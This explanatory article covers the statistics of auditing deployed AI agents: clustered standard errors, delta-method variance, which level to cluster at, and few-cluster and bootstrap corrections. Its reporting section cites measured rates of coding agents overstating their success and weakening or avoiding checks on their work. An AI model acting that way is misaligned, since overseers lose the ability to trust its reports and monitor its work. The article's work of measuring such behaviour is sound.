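With 100 users, a 95% interval extends 1.98 standard errors each way, from 5.5% to 9.9%. Treating the sessions as independent would give 6.0% to 9.4%.

This method doesn't require an estimate of the intraclass correlation because it adds up the deviations of each user's sessions from the expected number of failures before squaring. These deviations partly cancel if the sessions are unrelated, but add up to a large total if the sessions tend to fail together.

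Social scientists developed clustered standard errors, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied them to tests of language models, where the clusters are groups of related questions. Miller starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of items in the same cluster:

clustered standard error = √[SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of items, *s* is an item's score and *s̄* is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster. This calculation is the same as the one above, apart from the small correction in the fourth step.

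Miller measured how much the correction mattered on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34, a factor of 3.05. On MGSM, which repeats each maths question in several languages, the factor was 1.88. On RACE-H, which also groups questions by passage, it was 1.10. Squaring these factors gives design effects of 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. DROP and RACE-H are both reading tests with questions grouped by passage, so the presence of groups isn't enough to predict the size of the correction.

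*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) extends the method to other measures of a classifier's performance, such as sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches. An auditor who groups hand-checked sessions by user can use this extension to compute an interval for the share of failed sessions that an automated judge catches.

In one set of simulations, each cluster held 100 to 300 strongly correlated observations. When all observations in a cluster were equally correlated, 95% intervals that ignored the clusters contained the true value 18% to 45% of the time. When the correlation weakened with distance between observations, they did so 74% to 93% of the time. Most audits include far fewer sessions per user. With ten sessions per user and an ICC of 0.10, a 95% interval that ignores clustering would contain the true value about 84% of the time.

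### When the number of sessions also varies

The auditor in the example fixed the number of users at 100, but the number of sessions depends on which users are drawn, so both the numerator and the denominator of the pooled rate vary from sample to sample. Statisticians call such a rate a ratio estimator.

Companies that run online experiments face the same problem. They assign users at random to two versions of a website, but many of their measures count page views. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, describe how Microsoft's experimentation platform handles this. The delta method approximates a curved function by a straight line near its average value. For a failure rate, the approximation is:

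estimated rate − true rate ≈ (failures per user − true rate × sessions per user) / expected sessions per user

The numerator on the right is the average of the differences from the second step above. Each difference comes from one independently drawn user, so the ordinary formula for the variance of an average applies. Writing *r* for the pooled rate, this gives:

variance of the rate ≈ [Var(failures) − 2*r* × Cov(failures, sessions) + *r*² × Var(sessions)] / (number of users × average sessions²)

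For the invented deployment, the part in square brackets is 1.910 − 4.103 + 3.415, or 1.222. Dividing by 100 × 10² and taking the square root gives 1.1 points again. Using only the variance of the failures, 1.910, would give 1.4 points. This is too high because a sample with more heavy users has both more failures and more sessions, which partly cancel in the rate.

Deng and colleagues tested the delta method on simulated data with 1,000 clusters of very different sizes. The estimated rate had a true standard deviation of 0.0090 across repeated samples. The delta method gave an average standard error of 0.0091, while treating the observations as independent gave 0.0052. Intervals based on 0.0052 would contain the true rate only about 75% of the time.

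Deng and colleagues' derivation allows a user's failure rate to depend on how many sessions the user runs. Hong and colleagues assume that every observation has the same expected outcome, which isn't true when heavy users have lower failure rates. The formula is the same in both papers, but Deng and colleagues' assumptions fit a random sample of users better.

The standard error of the user-averaged rate is the standard deviation of the 100 users' failure rates divided by √100. In the example, the user-averaged rate is 18.5%, with a standard error of 2.7 points and an interval from 13.2% to 23.8%. It is less precise than the pooled rate because nine in ten users have only two sessions, so their rates can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

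The pooled rate depends mostly on the ten heavy users, who supply 82% of the sessions and account for 86 of the 119 in the sum of squares. A draw with five heavy users would give a pooled rate of about 9.8% on average, and one with 15 would give about 6.8%.

If sessions had unequal chances of selection, the auditor replaces each user's counts of failures and sessions with weighted totals and follows the same five steps.

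### Which level to cluster at

The five steps work with either users or organizations as the clusters. The clusters should generally be the highest-level units the auditor drew at random. An auditor who drew ten organizations and then some users in each should add up the differences by organization. This also accounts for similarity among one user's sessions, because they all belong to the same organization.

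*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that the need to cluster follows from the study's design, not from correlations in the data. It criticizes the common advice to cluster at the broadest level possible, because doing so can make intervals much too wide even in large samples.

To show this, they simulated ten million people in 100 groups. A treatment had an effect of +1 in half of the groups and −1 in the other half. They drew 1% of the people at random, ignoring the groups, and randomly assigned the treatment. The ordinary standard error was 0.007, and its 95% intervals contained the true average effect 95% of the time. The clustered standard error was 0.051, and its intervals always contained the true effect, so they were far wider than necessary. If the 100 groups had been a random draw from 1,000, the clustered standard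 error would have been correct. The data would look the same in both cases, so the researcher has to know how the sample was drawn.

The formal results of Abadie and colleagues concern treatment effects, but Anglin found the same pattern for a simple proportion. When a simulation drew 1,200 texts at random from 120,000, intervals that ignored authorship contained the true value about 95% of the time, even though texts by the same author were alike. When it drew authors first and then about 30 texts from each, intervals computed the same way contained the true value about 65% of the time.

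The right level also depends on what the auditor wants to claim.

| What the auditor drew | Claim about this month's log | Claim about future customers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sessions | No clustering | By organization |
| Random users from the full list | By user | By organization |
| Random organizations, then users | By organization | By organization |
| All organizations, then random users in each | By user, within each organization | By organization |

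The last row often causes disagreement. If a vendor has 20 customers and the audit covers all 20, it is a census of organizations and needs no clustering by organization to describe this month's log. Clustering is needed if the vendor uses the result to tell a 21st customer what to expect.

Suppose such an audit covers 2,000 sessions, ten from each of ten users in every organization, and 10% of them failed. With the planning correlations of 0.10 within users and 0.03 between colleagues, the interval is 8.3% to 11.7% for this month's log and 7.0% to 13.0% for future customers. An auditor can publish both intervals if they label each with the claim it supports.

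Even the wider interval applies to future customers only if they resemble the current ones. A company's first 20 customers may be unusually enthusiastic or technically skilled, and clustering can't correct for that.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for benchmarks. NIST's summary, *New Report*, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. Intervals for the second are wider because they also account for which questions were chosen. On GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the first measure but not the second.

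When an audit compares two versions of an agent, the interval for the difference should also reflect how the company assigned the versions. If it gave each organization one version, the auditor should cluster the standard error of the difference by organization, even if the audit drew sessions at random.

### Few clusters and resampling

A clustered standard error is itself an estimate, and it is unreliable when there are few clusters. In the simulations by Hong and colleagues, 95% intervals from 50 clusters contained the true value 91% to 95% of the time. With 200 clusters, they did so about 94% to 96% of the time.

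Anglin tested samples of five to 50 people and recommends two corrections. The first uses the *t*-distribution, whose multiplier is larger than 1.96 when there are few clusters. The second avoids the usual symmetric interval, which works badly for rates near 0% or 100%. Both start from an effective sample size:

adjusted effective sample size = [*p*(1 − *p*) / SE²] × (1.96/*t*)²

Here *p* is the estimated rate, SE is its clustered standard error, and *t* is the *t*-distribution multiplier with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. The auditor then uses the Agresti-Coull method, which adds two imaginary failures and two imaginary successes to this sample before calculating an ordinary interval. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, this interval contained the true value 94.7% of the time, compared with 93.0% without the *t* correction.

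The 100 users in the invented deployment contribute unequally to the pooled rate. Squaring the total number of sessions and dividing by the sum of the users' squared session counts gives 14.8, so the sample is roughly as informative as one with 15 users who have equal session counts. Using the multiplier for 15 clusters, 2.14, in the formula gives an adjusted effective sample size of 494 and an interval from 5.7% to 10.4%. Treating the 100 users as 15 is only a rough guide, but it makes the interval more cautious without widening it much.

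The cluster bootstrap can also produce an interval. Russo used it for the ICC by resampling whole repositories. Here the auditor draws 100 users with replacement from the 100 in the sample, keeps all of their sessions, and computes the pooled rate. The auditor repeats this at least a thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. Resampling individual sessions would again treat sessions from the same user as independent.

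Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated. Audits often involve such complications, for example when they combine weights with a correction for the judge's errors. The bootstrap has to resample the data the way the auditor sampled it. If the auditor sampled light and heavy users separately, the bootstrap should also resample them separately, and if the auditor sampled organizations first, it should resample organizations.

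The cluster bootstrap doesn't solve the problem of having few clusters, because it can only reuse the ones already in the sample. Anglin found that with about 30 texts per person and fewer than 20 people, the bootstrap's intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Adding an imaginary person with one success and one failure helped, but with 20 people the intervals still contained the true value only 91.7% of the time.

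A hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples people and then texts within each person, reached 94.7% with the same addition. But with about three texts per person, it gave wider intervals than necessary, and Anglin prefers the cluster bootstrap in that case. The invented deployment has users of both kinds, so neither finding applies directly. An auditor could simulate a log with similar session counts and see which method works better.

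If the sample has no failures, every bootstrap that adds no imaginary observations gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The auditor then needs an upper bound suited to rare failures.

### Why a multilevel model can give a different rate

A multilevel model treats each user's failure rate as a random draw from a distribution and estimates that distribution from the labels. It can include organizations as another level. Keller and colleagues recommend using such models, called generalized linear mixed models, alongside simple averages. They tested the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. According to NIST, a well-specified mixed model gave similar estimates of accuracy with narrower intervals, but required more assumptions about the data.

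A multilevel model can also show where the variation lies. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of benchmark tasks, but they answered the same question more consistently in one set than in the other. Similarly, two customers in an audit might have the same failure rate, but one might have a few users whose sessions nearly always fail, while the other has occasional failures among all its users. The first customer probably needs help with particular projects or settings.

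But the main figure the software prints often differs from the rate the auditor wants. For yes-or-no outcomes, these models usually work with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of failure divided by the chance of success. The printed intercept is the log-odds for a user in the middle of the distribution. Suppose this user has a 5% failure rate and users' log-odds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A user one standard deviation below the middle has a failure rate of 1.9%, and a user one standard deviation above has 12.5%. The high rates are further from 5% than the low ones, so the average over all users is about 7.3%.

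The auditor has to average the model's predicted failure rates over the distribution of users to get the user-averaged rate. Converting the intercept to a percentage gives only the typical user's rate, which is 5%.

The pooled rate may differ again, because it gives more weight to users with more sessions. In a simulation by Deng and colleagues, larger clusters had higher rates and the true pooled rate was 0.667. A linear mixed model, which doesn't use log-odds, estimated it at 0.547. When they used the model to estimate each cluster's rate and weighted those rates by cluster size, they got 0.662, but they found it hard to calculate a variance for this corrected estimate.

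This is less of a problem in benchmarks, where the evaluator usually decides how many times to run each question. In an audit, a multilevel model is better suited to studying differences between users and organizations than to producing the headline rate.

### What to report

Miller suggests printing the number of clusters and the number of questions next to each score. An audit of a deployed agent needs a few more details, which the table lists for the invented audit and for a published result. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research group Transluce judged 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and found severe overselling, where an agent badly overstates its success, in 1.8% of them.

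| Item | Invented audit | Severe overselling in SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling unit | User, 100 of 1,000 drawn at random | No random draw of users; developers shared their logs |
| Unit of the rate | Session, pooled | Session, pooled |
| Period | One month | Not given |
| Counts at every level | 20 organizations, 100 users, 1,000 sessions, 42,800 steps; 77 failed sessions | 4,788 sessions, about 86 of them severe; users not given |
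| Weights | Equal | Not given |
| Correlation | Design effect of 1.7 | Not given |
| Clustering level | User | Not given |
| Rate and 95% interval | 7.7% (5.7% to 10.4%) | 1.8%, with an interval shown as an error bar |

The Transluce post defines overselling and severity in detail and publishes the judge's instructions. Claude Opus 5 judged each session, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every "severe" verdict and could overturn it. This second check could remove false alarms but not find missed cases, so the true rate may well be higher than 1.8%.

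If the sessions were independent, the 95% interval would be 1.4% to 2.2%. Without the number of sessions per developer, a reader can't tell how much wider the interval should be, but the post's figures for another behavior suggest that it could be much wider. Severe monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens or avoids a check on its work, occurred in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions, or about 95. According to the post, almost half of these came from a single user, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit rules for code review.

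Suppose this user had 45 of the 95 cases and 500 of the 4,990 sessions. At the overall rate, 500 sessions would contain about 9.5 cases, so the user had 35.5 more than expected. In the clustered formula, this difference alone gives a standard error of at least 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.2 if the sessions were independent. The interval would run from at most 0.5% to at least 3.3%, instead of from 1.5% to 2.3%. The 500 sessions are a guess, but even with 1,000 the standard error would be at least 0.5 points. The post doesn't report a similar concentration for overselling, so this calculation can't be applied to the 1.8% overselling rate.

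An interval clustered by developer would treat these developers as a random sample of a larger group, but they volunteered their logs. If the claim covers only the 4,788 sessions, there is no sampling error, because the judge read them all. The remaining uncertainty is whether the judge's verdicts are correct.

At least 202 sessions have a verdict on monitor evasion but none on overselling. If the 4,788 sessions with an overselling verdict are a subset of the 4,990 with a monitor evasion verdict, the overselling rate for the full set could be anywhere from 1.7%, if none of the other 202 sessions had a severe case, to 5.8%, if all of them did. The upper figure is very unlikely, but even a few missing verdicts can matter when failures are rare, so an audit should explain why they are missing.

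In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' observational dataset, exactly one system answered each prompt. A difference between two models may therefore come from differences in their users and tasks, and the Transluce post warns against such comparisons for this reason.

### Signs of a mistaken unit

When weekly failure rates vary more than their intervals imply, the auditor has often counted the wrong unit. If the agent and its users stay the same, the standard deviation of the weekly rates should be close to the standard error reported for each week. Suppose eight weekly audits each report a standard error of 0.8 points, but their rates have a standard deviation of 1.6. The variance is four times what the standard errors imply, and chance alone would produce a variance ratio above 2 only about 5% of the time. The auditor may have treated sessions from the same users as independent. But the agent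 may also have changed, or a fault may have affected everyone in one week. In that case, an interval from a single week can't be used for the failure rate in a typical week, even if the auditor clusters by user.

A rate that changes sharply when one customer joins depends too heavily on a few large units. If an automated account with 5,000 sessions and a 1% failure rate joined the invented deployment, the pooled rate would fall from 7.7% to 5.5%, while the user-averaged rate would stay at about 18.5%. The pooled rate would still be correct, but a reader could easily mistake the fall for an improvement in the agent. Reporting the largest user's share of sessions, and the rate without that user, shows how much that user affects the result.

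The easiest way to check for a wrong denominator is to multiply the failure rate by it and compare the result with the number of failures in the log. In the invented deployment, multiplying the user-averaged rate of 18.5% by 10,000 sessions gives 1,850 failures, but the log has 770. The two differ because the rate's denominator is users, not sessions.

The Transluce post contains a small error of this kind. Its conclusion gives rates of 1.9% and 1.8% for all 8,600 sessions, but those rates apply only to the sessions from SWE-chat. The other sessions came from Transluce's own use of coding agents, and 0.1% of them contained severe overselling. At 1.8%, the 8,600 sessions would contain about 155 severe cases of overselling, but the counts from the two sources add up to about 90, or 1.1%.
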